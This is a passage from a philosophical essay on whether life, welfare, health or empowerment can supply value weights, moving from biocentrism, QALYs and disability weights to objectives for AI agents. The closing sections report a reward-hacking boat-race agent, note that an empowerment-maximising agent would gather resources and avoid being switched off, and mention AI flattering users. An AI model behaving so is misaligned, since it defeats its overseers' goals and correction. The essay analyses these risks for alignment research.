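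The British philosopher Robin Attfield distinguishes moral standing from moral significance. In his view, everything alive has standing, so its good counts for something, but how much it counts depends on its capacities. He thinks creatures flourish by developing and exercising the capacities characteristic of their kind, and he gives self-awareness and autonomy much more weight than growth. A tree's good may count for so little that it matters only when other considerations are evenly balanced.

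The idea that flourishing consists in using one's capacities fits living things well, since an oak that cannot grow is plainly doing badly. But Attfield's weights do not follow from this idea. They can't be derived by arguing that people can do everything an oak can and more, because people can't photosynthesise, and nearly all the food on Earth depends on organisms that can. To rank autonomy above photosynthesis, Attfield has to think that autonomy is the more valuable capacity, so his ranking mostly concerns mind even though his account of flourishing concerns life.

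Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, tries to close this gap in *Life's Intrinsic Value* (2001). He starts from the satisfaction of a creature's preferences, which most people already value, and asks what a preference is. On several theories in the philosophy of mind, it is an inner state that represents a goal and moves the creature towards it. Much simpler organisms have states that work in a similar way. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, so they swim down into mud, away from oxygen that would harm them. Agar counts such states as primitive relatives of preferences and concludes that even these organisms have some intrinsic value, though organisms with richer representations and goals have more.

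Agar's theory has the best claim of the three to satisfy derivation, because representation of this simple kind may be part of how living things stay alive. The ranking fact falls somewhere between life and mind, but its value comes from mind. Agar starts from human preferences, which matter to the people who have them, and argues that bacteria resemble us. A critic can reply that the resemblance leaves out what made preferences valuable, since nothing matters to the bacterium. It is also unclear why richer representation should make an organism more valuable rather than just cleverer. A biologist would not think a tapeworm less valuable for having lost most of the senses that its free-living relatives use, since it no longer needs them.

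### Welfare ranges

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has ranked species by a standard other than life. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* covers eleven farmed species and assumes that hedonism is true. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in. Multiplying the range by the animal's lifespan gives its capacity for welfare. If an animal has half a person's range and lives for 10 years to a person's 80, its capacity is one-sixteenth of the person's.

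Nobody can directly measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the researchers assumed that feelings help animals learn and make decisions, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of about a hundred traits connected with those functions. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and do something else. They fed the results into several models and ran repeated random simulations to get a range of estimates, on a scale where humans score 1 by definition. They also adjusted for how fast animals may experience events and for the chance that a species feels nothing.

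| Animal | Middle estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |

The figure for chickens concerns the intensity of experience at a given moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. The researchers use such figures to compare changes. Suppose a hen's range is a tenth of a person's, and moving her out of a cage takes her from half as badly off as a hen can be to a quarter as badly off. A year of that improvement is then worth 0.025 years of healthy human life, or about nine days.

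The estimates are very uncertain. The table's highest estimate for the pig is about two hundred times its lowest. Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders and finds it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but left that result alone because it had no principled way to correct it. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, Browning identifies a deeper problem. If two animals show different signs of distress, they may be suffering to different degrees, or suffering equally and showing it differently, and we cannot tell which from the data.

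Comparisons of welfare across species depend as much on assumptions as on data. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* points out that the gap between people and other animals would probably widen if friendship, knowledge and meaningful work were good in themselves. Višak's *Capacity for Welfare across Species* argues instead that species with different mental abilities have the same capacity for welfare.

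The team later turned the project into a book for Oxford University Press, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer reports that the basic method is unchanged and expects the estimates to change as scientists learn more. The book's mean estimates are 0.44 for pigs (the earlier median was 0.515), 0.40 for chickens (earlier 0.332) and 0.24 for carp (earlier 0.089). The comparison is rough because means and medians can differ. The book combines three models, weighted by judgement at 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

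In a forum post, *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, a reader tried to extend the earlier method to plants and microbes. He gave each bacterium a range of about 0.00004. Multiplied by 10³⁰ bacteria, the total is nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ times that for humanity. Fischer replied that the models were never meant for organisms that are extremely unlikely to feel anything, though he could not say exactly where "extremely unlikely" begins. He added that the team now stands behind only what it published in the book, and that people should rely on orders of magnitude rather than precise figures.

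So the method ranks a pig above a bee, with many reservations, because both may have experiences, but it can't be used to judge whether an oak is worth more than a fern. A biocentrist who used these estimates would have to treat all life that feels nothing as worthless, or find another standard for it.

### Equality as a verdict

Taylor would say that the search for a ranking is a mistake. Gene Spitler objected that, on Taylor's view, killing insects and wildflowers is as bad as killing people. *In Defense of Biocentrism* (Taylor, 1983) defends the biocentric outlook as a reasonable way to see the world. Elsewhere, Taylor compares belief in human superiority with the old belief that nobles were born worth more than peasants. People who gave up that belief had concluded that there was no difference in inborn worth to measure.

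This is a serious reply. Someone who examines the proposed grounds for ranking organisms and rejects them all has concluded that organisms are equal in worth. That does not imply that all lives go equally well, just as a nurse can treat her patients as equals without thinking them equally happy. Taylor can therefore say that an oak with honey fungus is doing worse than its healthy neighbour, and still deny that either is worth more. But equal worth was never meant to show whether the midwife has a better life than the copyist, so he needs some other part of his theory to answer that question.

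The comparison with nobles also has a weakness. People rejected inherited rank largely because peasants turned out to be like nobles in the ways that matter: they suffer, love their children and make plans. An oak does none of these things. Taylor replies that such abilities seem important to us only because they are ours, but a pig's pain would matter to the pig even if no human had ever existed.

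Equal worth also has consequences that few egalitarians act on. When a hospital has one ventilator and two similar patients, drawing lots is a fair way to choose, because the patients have equal worth. Now suppose a firefighter has time to save either an orphaned child or a geranium from a burning house. Neither threatens the other, and whichever is left behind will die. Taylor's principle of distributive justice seems to require drawing lots here too. An egalitarian could say the firefighter should save the child because human beings owe one another special loyalty. But an egalitarian who thinks the child should be saved for its own sake, because it has more to lose, has ranked the child above the geranium.

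## Health: can biological function supply the weights?

A health service can treat all its patients as equals and still not know how to spend its money. Suppose it can pay either for hip replacements, which let people walk without pain, or for a drug that gives people with cancer another four months of life. The two treatments do different kinds of good, so to compare them the service needs a single measure that covers both longer life and better health.

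The usual measure is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. Health economists give each state of health a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and multiply it by the number of years a person spends in that state. Ten years at a weight of 0.5 come to 10 × 0.5 = 5 QALYs, the same as five years in full health. A weighted sum like this would have let the copyist catch up with the midwife by living longer, but public bodies act on QALY totals.

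One of them is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which helps decide what Britain's National Health Service pays for. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), NICE raised its standard limit in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. A £60,000 treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years adds 2 QALYs at £30,000 each, which is within the new range.

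QALYs give the midwife and the copyist the same score, 80, because each woman lives eighty years in good health. This is not a fault, since QALYs are meant only to rank states of health. But that ranking depends entirely on the weights.

### The time trade-off

Many of the weights in use are for health states described by a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. A patient reports how much trouble she has with moving about, looking after herself, her usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of these five has five levels, from no problems to extreme ones, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. The questionnaire only describes the states, so to value them, researchers ask members of the public how much life they would give up to avoid them.

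*Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) sets out the question used to find the weight. An interviewer asks the respondent to choose between two lives. In Life A, she lives ten more years in full health and then dies. In Life B, she also lives ten more years and then dies, but with certain health problems, such as severe pain and difficulty dressing. If she picks Life A, the interviewer shortens it and asks again, adjusting its length until she finds the two lives about equally good. If six years in full health seem as good to her as ten with the problems, the weight is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

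Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in the worst states. For them, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to the start of Life B. A respondent might then find seven healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten with the problems. She would give up three healthy years to avoid the ten with the problems, so the weight is (7 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.3. Janssen and colleagues interviewed 121 people in Rotterdam. The average weight was 0.946 for slight trouble walking and −0.104 for the worst of the ten states they tested.

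The calculation assumes that the weight stays the same however long the state lasts, so that someone who would give up four years out of ten would also give up eight out of twenty. This is doubtful, because the father of a small child might refuse to give up any of the next ten years, wanting to see her grow up, but be willing to give up several years out of forty.

Unlike Mill's judges, many people who answer these questions have never had the health problems they are valuing and have to imagine ten years of severe pain from a few words on a screen.

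### New weights for the same bodies

A list of weights for all the states is called a value set. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's British trade association, reports that on 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed it would adopt a new UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L. The new set replaces one for an older, three-level version of the questionnaire. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, based the new weights on interviews with 1,200 adults about 102 states and estimated the remaining weights with a statistical model. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* dates the interviews to January–September 2023. The old weights came from interviews in the 1990s.

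The value of the worst possible state has hardly changed, from −0.594 to −0.567. But OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* describes large changes elsewhere. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities now count for relatively more, and trouble with walking and self-care for relatively less. The new weights are also higher on average, especially for mild and moderate problems.

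These changes affect which treatments look worth buying. Suppose a patient's state had a weight of 0.6 in the old set and has 0.7 in the new one. A cure that gives her five years of full health instead of five years in this state used to add 5 × 0.4 = 2 QALYs and now adds 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If the cure costs £60,000, its price per QALY rises from £30,000 to £40,000, which is above NICE's limit. But a drug that keeps the same patient alive for five more years without improving her health now adds 3.5 QALYs instead of 3.

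The patient's body is the same under both sets of weights. NICE argued for the new set partly on the grounds that the public's view of what matters in health has probably changed since the 1990s. OHE, a health economics research organisation, cautions that the questionnaire and interview method also changed, so a change in attitudes may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the weights depend on what people say they prefer and on how researchers ask them. OHE points out that when asked how the health system should treat patients near the end of life, many people favour better quality of life over longer life. Yet the new weights, which come from questions about respondents' own health, tend to favour treatments that lengthen life.

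QALYs therefore distinguish very well between states of health, but their standard comes from outside biology. Someone who bases value on life would want weights that come from facts about living bodies and don't change with opinion.

### Boorse on normal function

The philosopher Christopher Boorse made the best-known attempt to define health by such facts. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), he argues that health is normal functioning and that a doctor can recognise it without making any value judgement.

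His definition begins with a reference class, a group of organisms with the same functional design, such as girls aged seven to nine. A part's normal function is whatever it typically contributes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helps anyone survive, so pumping is their function. A member of the class is healthy if each of her parts is ready to perform its normal functions at least as efficiently as is typical. A disease is an internal state that reduces one of these abilities below the typical level. A newborn who can't walk is therefore healthy, because newborns typically can't, while an adult who can't walk is not. A later version, quoted in *Health and Disease* (2019), also counts limitations caused by the environment as diseases, which allows a disease to be common.

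Boorse, like Foot, judges an organism by the standard of its kind, but he takes that standard from what is statistically typical, so he need not ask whether justice belongs to the human form of life. His theory also does not imply that a good father of three is less healthy than a deceitful father of twelve, because it assesses how well a person's parts work rather than how many descendants she leaves. As Boorse points out, parents do not become healthier with each child.

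The theory clearly ranks some states. If two men of fifty are alike except that one has failing kidneys, he is the less healthy of the two, and this follows from an account of how living things work. But Boorse separates this judgement from any about how well the men's lives are going. He counts short-sightedness as a disease even in a man it keeps out of the infantry. He does not count being short as a disease, although he thinks it may lower a person's quality of life far more than a minor allergy does. He also denies that calling something a disease implies that anyone should treat it. So he did not offer his theory as a source of weights, and the question is whether someone else could use it as one.

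A deaf woman hears less well than is typical for her age, and a man with chronic back pain may bend and lift less well than is typical for his. Both are diseased by Boorse's definition, but the definition doesn't determine which of them is worse off.

Statistics alone can't determine how much weight each biological function should get. A woman's sense of smell might be worse than that of 99 per cent of her age group, and a man's kidneys worse than those of 95 per cent of his. His condition is likely to be much more serious, even though hers is rarer.

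### Efficiency at what?

Daniel Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, defends a revised version of Boorse's theory that emphasizes how well parts work rather than how common each level of functioning is. He defines one set of capacities as more efficient than another, for a given goal in a given environment, if it makes a system more likely to reach that goal. Suppose George can't walk more than a couple of blocks before his right hip hurts too much, while Peter can't jog but can walk for miles. Peter's hip is healthier than George's, and Peter is healthier than George if the two men are otherwise alike. We can say this without knowing how many people have hips like theirs.

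Comparing hips is easy because they do the same job. Even two thyroid glands are harder to compare when one is overactive and the other underactive. The thyroid helps to regulate many processes, and the hormone level that best suits one may not suit another. Hausman also asks how we should compare colour blindness, astigmatism and short sight. Each impairs a different part of seeing, and how much it matters depends on what a person has to see. As a child, the economist Herbert Simon discovered that he was colour-blind when he had trouble finding ripe strawberries. A short-sighted child might have picked them without trouble but been unable to read the blackboard.

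Goals can also conflict within one animal. A female octopus tends her eggs until she starves. If a surgeon cuts her optic nerves, she stops and survives. The operation makes her body worse at reproducing and better at staying alive. Hausman thinks it may be best in many such cases to assess reproduction and survival separately and remain ambivalent about which condition is healthier overall.

So efficiency gives only a partial ranking. If one person does at least as well as another in every function, and better in some, she is healthier. If each does better in something, we can't combine the results until we decide how much each goal matters. Suppose a deaf woman scores 10 for hearing and 90 for movement, and a man with a bad back scores 90 and 40. With equal weights, his average is higher, by 65 to 50. If movement counts for three times as much as hearing, hers is higher, by 70 to 52.5.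 The result depends both on how well the two bodies work and on a judgement about what is worth being able to do.

In a later paper that Hausman quotes, Boorse replies that deficient function simply means a much smaller contribution to the goals than average, and that this idea is arithmetical, not evaluative. Since all functions ultimately serve survival and reproduction, a defender could try to score every loss by how far it reduces a person's chances of surviving and having children. Hausman mentions this option, which would put deafness and back pain on the same scale.

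But such scores would make very poor weights for QALYs. QALYs already count the years a person survives, so a weight based on survival would count length twice. Only reproduction would be left to distinguish one year of life from another. If two women of seventy will each live ten more years, but one will be in constant pain, their remaining years would be equally good on this scale because neither will have more children.

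A defender could answer that constant pain is itself a malfunction, because the woman's nerves signal damage where there is none. That may be true, but we can't tell how bad a malfunction is from its degree. A faulty sense of smell might signal smoke just as constantly where there is no fire. This would be a nuisance, but most people would much prefer it to the pain because of how pain feels.

Biology can still help considerably. Hausman expects that as physiologists learn more about the body, their judgments of how well a part works will depend less on whether a condition looks unpleasant or makes people unhappy. That would make the partial ranking more objective and perhaps more extensive. Other recent theories don't try to produce weights. In *What Health Is*, Hundertmark (2026) argues that an organism is healthy if it has the abilities it would have if all its traits with evolved functions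 were fully functional. He presents this chiefly as an account of which organisms are healthy.

Some critics doubt that the different forms of ill health have anything measurable in common. *What makes a health system good?* lists influenza, depression, spina bifida, herpes and rheumatoid arthritis, and says that treating them all as reducing one thing called health requires a substantive assumption.

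### Public and private value

Hausman concludes that policymakers need to value states of health, and proposes a way to do so. In *Valuing health*, he distinguishes private from public value. The private value of a state depends on the activities and goals that a particular person has already chosen. Stiff fingers, for example, are a disaster for a pianist but a minor irritation for a swimming coach. The public value depends on the whole range of important activities and goals, so it takes account of choices that a person might still want to make. According to the Centre for Medical Humanities, Hausman's book on the subject bases public value on how far a state limits people's activities and how much suffering it causes.

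This proposal stays closer to biology than the time trade-off does, since what a body can do limits what a person can do. It is also more practical, because the weights need not change whenever a survey finds that attitudes have changed. But we cannot learn from physiology which activities are important, or how many lost activities would be as bad as a month of severe pain. Hausman takes from liberal political philosophy the idea that governments should protect a wide range of choices. He is open about using a standard from outside biology, so its use is an objection to his view only if someone presents the result as a measurement of life.

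One could instead set the weights by how well people's lives go. Hausman argues that nobody can measure well-being in the way policy requires. Alexandrova, in *Is Well-being Measurable after All?*, replies that he relies on a demanding conception of well-being and is too pessimistic about existing measures. If she is right, the weights could come from well-being, but that would not help anyone hoping to derive them from function.

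### Which of two people is healthier?

The Global Burden of Disease project estimates how much health people around the world lose to each disease and injury. It asks the public about health rather than about their preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, defends this focus on health against the philosopher John Broome, who argued that the project should measure how disease affects well-being.

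The project's disability weights reverse the QALY scale, so 0 means full health and 1 means death. Ten years at a disability weight of 0.5 count as five years of health lost. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* describes the surveys behind the weights. Researchers questioned adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania, Hungary, Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States, and ran another survey online that anyone could take. Respondents read descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier. Researchers used the answers to calculate weights for 235 health states. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* explains that each description used everyday language and was at most 35 words long.

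Statisticians turn such choices into numbers by assuming that the more respondents agree about which of two people is healthier, the further apart the two states of health are. In the simplest version, two states lie one unit apart if 84 per cent of respondents call the first person healthier, and two units apart if 98 per cent do. But people can agree widely about a small difference. Nearly everyone would say that a man with mild anaemia is healthier than a man with mild anaemia and a wart, so this pair taken alone would place the two states far apart on the scale, even though the difference is trivial. Combining answers about many pairs should reduce such errors, though it may not remove them.

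The choices also don't show where any state lies between full health and death. To find that, the researchers asked some respondents to compare the benefits of health programmes. If someone thinks that saving 1,000 people from death does as much good as sparing 2,000 people a lifelong condition, the condition gets a weight of 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5. This is a question about value, and the answers set the scale for all the other weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* cites earlier findings that the public answers this question poorly in web surveys, and it anchors its own weights to the project's existing ones instead.

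*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports on a 2019 survey that used the same method. Its 37,318 respondents each compared fifteen pairs and answered three questions about programmes. The highest weight was 0.707, for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck, and the lowest was 0.004, for mild anaemia. By these weights, living ten years with the injury is equivalent to losing about seven years of health, and living ten years with the anaemia is equivalent to losing about fifteen days.

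The Japanese weights correlated closely with those from the project's 2013 round, but for 55 of the 226 health states in both sets, one weight was more than twice the other. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, a report on the 2015 round, however, says that the project's own surveys had found no systematic differences by education, income or population. The project kept the 2013 weights and said it would continue to use a global average for worldwide comparisons even if such differences were found. In the 2021 round, the weights still came from the same nine countries and the internet survey. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, surveyed households in Lavender Hill, a poor part of Cape Town, because it was unclear whether the global weights represented the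 preferences of people with so little money.

A defender of function could explain some of this variation. Losing the use of a leg interferes more with getting food where the roads are steep and unpaved, so the same injury may reduce function more in one place than in another. But we can't tell from the surveys whether respondents disagree about how much an injury interferes with life or about how much the interference matters. Physiology doesn't determine how much deafness counts against pain, so respondents asked whether a deaf person or a person in pain is healthier have to weigh the two losses themselves, even though the question sounds like one about biological fact.

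### What disabled people say about their lives

Many people with lasting disabilities say their lives go well, often much better than others expect. Disabled critics therefore object that surveys of the general public record how frightening a disability looks to people who have never lived with it. A sighted respondent who imagines being blind may think mainly of the first weeks rather than of life twenty years later, when a blind woman may have a job, friends and a way of getting about.

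This objection matters most when lives are at stake. If using a wheelchair has a weight of 0.6, saving a wheelchair user who will live another ten years adds 6 QALYs, while saving someone in full health who will live just as long adds 10. The wheelchair user may see no reason why her ten years should count for less, especially if she enjoys her life just as much as the other person does.

The most common reply is that such reports may reflect *recalibration*, a change in how people use the scale, rather than *adaptation*, a real improvement in which people learn new skills, change their aims and come to live better than they did at first. A patient who has recalibrated may call her health "good" and mean good for someone with her illness. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes a version of the time trade-off in which patients say how much of their own remaining life they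 would give up for perfect health. This makes recalibration less likely, because a year is the same length for everybody. The possibility of recalibration gives researchers a reason to ask better questions, but it doesn't justify ignoring what disabled people say. People who have never had a condition can also misjudge it.

Taking the weights from patients would create a problem of its own: the better people cope with a condition, the less a cure would seem to be worth. A deaf woman who would not give up even a month of life to hear again gives her state a weight of 1. Saving her life then counts as much as saving anyone else's, but restoring her hearing adds no QALYs, so a health service would have no reason to offer the treatment to people like her who might want it.

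Hausman's distinction between health and well-being helps with the second half of this problem. He can accept that the deaf woman's life goes as well as anyone's and still say that deafness rules out activities many people value, which is a good reason to fund treatment. Boorse's theory also counts her deafness as a disease, whatever she says about her life. But if her life goes as well as it would have with hearing, a loss of function need not make a life worse, and function is a poor guide to how good a life is.

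Neither distinction solves the problem of whose life to save. If deafness lowers the public value of a deaf woman's health state, ten years of her life still count for less than ten years of a hearing woman's. NICE accepts that the new value set may disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions in another way, by making their treatments look less cost-effective. A health service could count every year of life it saves as a full year, whatever the patient's state, and use the weights only to compare improvements in health. Its reason would be that patients have equal worth, which it could not have learned from physiology or a survey.

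## Objectives for artificial agents based on survival, options or flourishing

A health service that gives deafness the wrong weight will fund some of the wrong treatments, but patients and doctors will see the results and can complain. An artificial agent that acts on a faulty measure may go much further before anyone corrects it. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn more of a numerical reward. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race.

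A mother who says that health matters more than anything does not keep her children indoors all winter to stop them catching colds. She also cares about many things she didn't mention, and they limit what she does for health. An agent that maximises a score has no such limits unless somebody adds them. It will choose a plan that scores 101 over one that scores 100, even if the higher-scoring plan destroys something that nobody thought to score.

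The danger grows as the agent becomes more capable. A weak agent chooses among ordinary options, in which more life and better lives often go together. A village with clean water, for instance, usually has more people alive, and they are happier. A more capable agent can reach unusual options that provide more of one without the other. Gabriel warns that even when a measure is almost right, the outcome that maximises it could be disastrous.

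### Four worlds

Suppose a very powerful agent can bring about any of four worlds. The table gives each world an invented score from 0 to 10 on three measures of life.

| World | Biomass | Energy use | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People living alongside wild plants and animals | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A planet of fast-growing algae | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Machines that spread in order to use energy | 0 | 9 | 0 |
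| A sedated, long-lived humanity | 4 | 4 | 9 |

An agent that maximised biomass would choose the algae, one that maximised energy use would choose the machines, and one that maximised person-years would sedate everybody. Effective accelerationists would also have to welcome the machines if they counted only captured energy. Most people would choose the first world, but it doesn't come top on any of the three measures.

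Combining the measures does not reliably help. If we add the scores, the sedated world scores higher than the first world, 17 to 15. If we multiply biomass by 3 and energy use by 2 before adding, the first world scores higher, 30 to 29, but we would have picked those weights only because they give the answer we wanted.

We could instead judge each world by its lowest score, on the grounds that a good world should not do badly in any respect. The first world then beats the sedated one 5 to 4. But a capable agent looking for a still higher score might plant forests around the sleepers and run more machinery for them until the sedated world scored 6 on everything. That world would beat the first under the lowest-score rule and under any set of positive weights, because none of the three measures records whether anybody is awake.

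### From survival to five values

The simplest life-centred objective would be to promote life. *Synthesis* (Conroy, 2025), a post on a philosophy forum, proposes "Life = Good" as the axiom of all value, since nobody can value anything without being alive. Another member asked why a person's life is worth more than a Swiss chard's. Conroy answered that more complex forms of life have more "expression potential" and therefore more value. But expression potential is a second standard and, like Attfield's weights for different capacities, it does not follow from the idea of life. Conroy also calls his framework purely descriptive, with no "should" in it. If so, an agent could not use it to decide what to do.

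Hou and Green (2023) make a more careful proposal in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend or value. Developers often train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Hou and Green ask what the models should be helpful for. They answer with five values derived from what human beings need to continue as a species.

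The derivation starts with survival, for which people need food, shelter and health. But everyone ages and dies, so people must also have children and leave them an environment they can live in, which Hou and Green call sustainable intergenerational existence. The third value is society, because nobody can survive alone. The fourth is education, because skilled people die and human beings lack the detailed instincts of other animals, so each generation has to teach the next. The fifth is truth, because people with badly mistaken beliefs eat poisonous plants and walk off cliffs. These are needs of groups, so a person who has no children has not failed at anything.

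This is a good example of getting several values out of one. It would also keep an agent from choosing the algae or the machines, since neither world has any people in it. But when we need something, we usually need only enough of it. Hou and Green say that our beliefs have to be only "true enough". A government that teaches sound farming and medicine but lies about its own history may meet that requirement for centuries. Two societies can therefore survive equally well even if people in only one of them can find out what their rulers have done. Hou and Green say that their values also provide a foundation for flourishing if we interpret them more fully. The needs of survival do not determine how much more fully, so that standard has to come from somewhere else.

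The derivation also depends on present conditions. People need society because only other people can feed them as babies and nurse them when they are ill, and they need education because someone has to know how to grow wheat. If machines did all this reliably, the species could continue without schools, friendships or many true beliefs, and even the sedated world might last. An argument from what people need to survive is therefore weakest when the agents are most capable, which is when a good objective matters most. Hou and Green say that AI should help people form relationships with one another rather than replace them. That seems right, but the reason can't be that the species would otherwise die out.

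They also argue that anyone who rejects one of the five values falls into absurdity. They call it a contradiction to value extinction, because that means wanting a world in which nobody values anything. This is a grim thing to want, but it isn't contradictory. A firefighter can want a world without fires, although nobody would need firefighters there. The argument also covers only people who seek the opposite of each value, such as someone who tries to believe falsehoods, whereas most people who care little about truth just don't look for it very hard.

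Hou and Green hold that "survival must precede flourishing". They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that humanity must exist because morality would otherwise vanish from the universe. Their principle is sensible advice about which problem to work on first, but as an instruction to an optimiser it could mean giving survival strict priority. Suppose one plan leaves people free and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, while another sedates everyone and carries a 0.9 per cent risk. An agent that gave survival strict priority would choose sedation to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

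Hou and Green expect societies to interpret the five values differently, sometimes in conflicting ways, and they leave open whether an AI system could be aligned with people who disagree. They also suggest that every species has its own list of basic values. If so, somebody would have to decide which species takes precedence in a conflict, as biocentrists must.

### Empowerment

Other researchers start from what an agent can do instead of what it needs. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it later. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of actions to the resulting state. If we think of the actions as a message and the resulting state as what is received, the capacity is the largest amount of information about the actions that the state can carry.

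In symbols, where A is the sequence of actions and S is the later state:

empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. We take the maximum over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Suppose a man has two buttons, and a lamp comes on half the time whichever he presses. Knowing which button he pressed doesn't help us predict the lamp, so the two terms are equal and his empowerment is zero.

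The formula becomes much simpler if every action has one definite result. The second term is then zero, because no uncertainty about the resulting state is left once we know the actions. The first term is largest when every state the agent can reach is equally likely. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, concludes that in such a world empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

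A robot that can move one square north, south, east or west on a large grid has 16 possible sequences of two moves. Many of these lead to the same squares, so it can reach only 9 squares, and its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If it starts in a corner, where moving into a wall leaves it in place, it can reach 6 squares and has about 2.6 bits. A robot that maximised its empowerment would therefore keep away from corners.

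An agent that seeks empowerment behaves like a sensible animal. A fox with several exits from its den is safer than a fox with one. A dead fox can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. Staying alive is therefore part of staying empowered, which makes the measure attractive to someone who bases value on life. It also avoids some of the problems with measures based on energy use, since an electric kettle uses a lot of power but has no choices.

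However, eight reachable states always give 3 bits, no matter what the states are like. A woman who can walk into any of eight rooms in a library has 3 bits, and so does a prisoner who can walk into any of eight identical cells, if he can tell them apart. The midwife and the copyist get the same score if they can each reach the same number of states.

The number of states also depends on how finely we divide them, much as Spencer's totals depended on how finely he counted acts. If a single switch controlled the lamps in all eight rooms, the number of states would double to 16 and the woman would gain a bit. Ten independent switches give 10 bits, because there are 1,024 ways to set them, while deciding whether to marry gives 1 bit. An agent trying to increase someone's empowerment could easily do it by giving her more switches.

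### Power for people

An agent that maximised its own empowerment would have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI agents should instead increase human power and manage the balance of power between humans and AI agents. They use "power" to mean the ability to pursue diverse goals, and regard it as essential for well-being.

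*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds such an objective in steps, starting with one person's ability to attain one possible goal. Combining this ability over all the goals the person might have gives individual power, and combining individual power over everybody gives humanity's power at that moment. The objective then combines humanity's power over future times and over possible futures. The agent needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would behave if they had them, but it does not have to know what anyone actually wants.

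Each layer involves a choice about how to combine the numbers. Suppose one policy would give two people power scores of 9 and 1, and another would give them 5 and 4. Adding the scores puts the first policy ahead, 10 to 9. Adding their square roots instead, so that extra power counts for less the more a person has, puts the second ahead, about 4.2 to 4. Heitzig and Potham choose a measure that is averse to inequality and to risk. They also want the agent to maximise it only "softly", which means that it tends to choose actions with higher scores but does not always choose the highest. They conclude that this might be safer than maximising people's utility directly.

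Counting states and counting goals can give very different results. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the example of a person in a hall with several rooms she might want to enter and a board of pixels she might flip. A robot controls which of her actions work. Under one policy, she can flip any pixel but can't enter any room, and under the other, the robot takes her to whichever room she chooses but she can't flip any pixels.

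Suppose there are 7 pixels, 10 rooms and 10 moments at which she can act, and we count whole sequences of states. Under the first policy she can flip one pixel or do nothing at each moment, which gives her 3 bits each time and 30 bits in total. Under the second she can enter any of the 10 rooms at any of the 10 moments, or wait throughout, which gives 101 possible histories, or about 6.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore keep her in the hall with the pixels, where her capability to reach any of her goals is zero because they all involve the rooms.

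Counting goals is an improvement, and it also rules out the sedated world, because sleeping people can't pursue anything. But the extra information in the measure comes from the list of goals, which someone has to draw up. If flipping pixels were on the list, the first policy would look much better. If poisoning a well were on it, an agent would have a reason to help people become able to poison wells, unless the loss to everyone else outweighed the poisoner's gain. And if we list "play the violin" once and "copy a ledger" a thousand times, for a thousand different ledgers, the measure may count the copyist as powerful.

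Even with a good list of goals, the ability to reach them measures what people could do, and a person may live well by giving up options. A woman who enters a strict religious order gives up most of the other lives she could have led. She may think it the best decision she ever made, but an agent that maximised her power would count it as a loss and might try to delay it. A defender can answer that the agent should protect her power to make such decisions, including ones that reduce her power later. This is sensible, but it gives special weight to her own judgement about how to live, in addition to the number of goals she can reach.

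### Several theories of flourishing

Researchers can also admit from the start that their standard of quality does not come from life. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research has concentrated too much on preventing harm. An AI system can avoid every forbidden act and still flatter its users, and people may prefer flattery to the truth or a quick answer to real understanding. The paper compares alignment to medicine, where a good doctor promotes health as well as treating disease.

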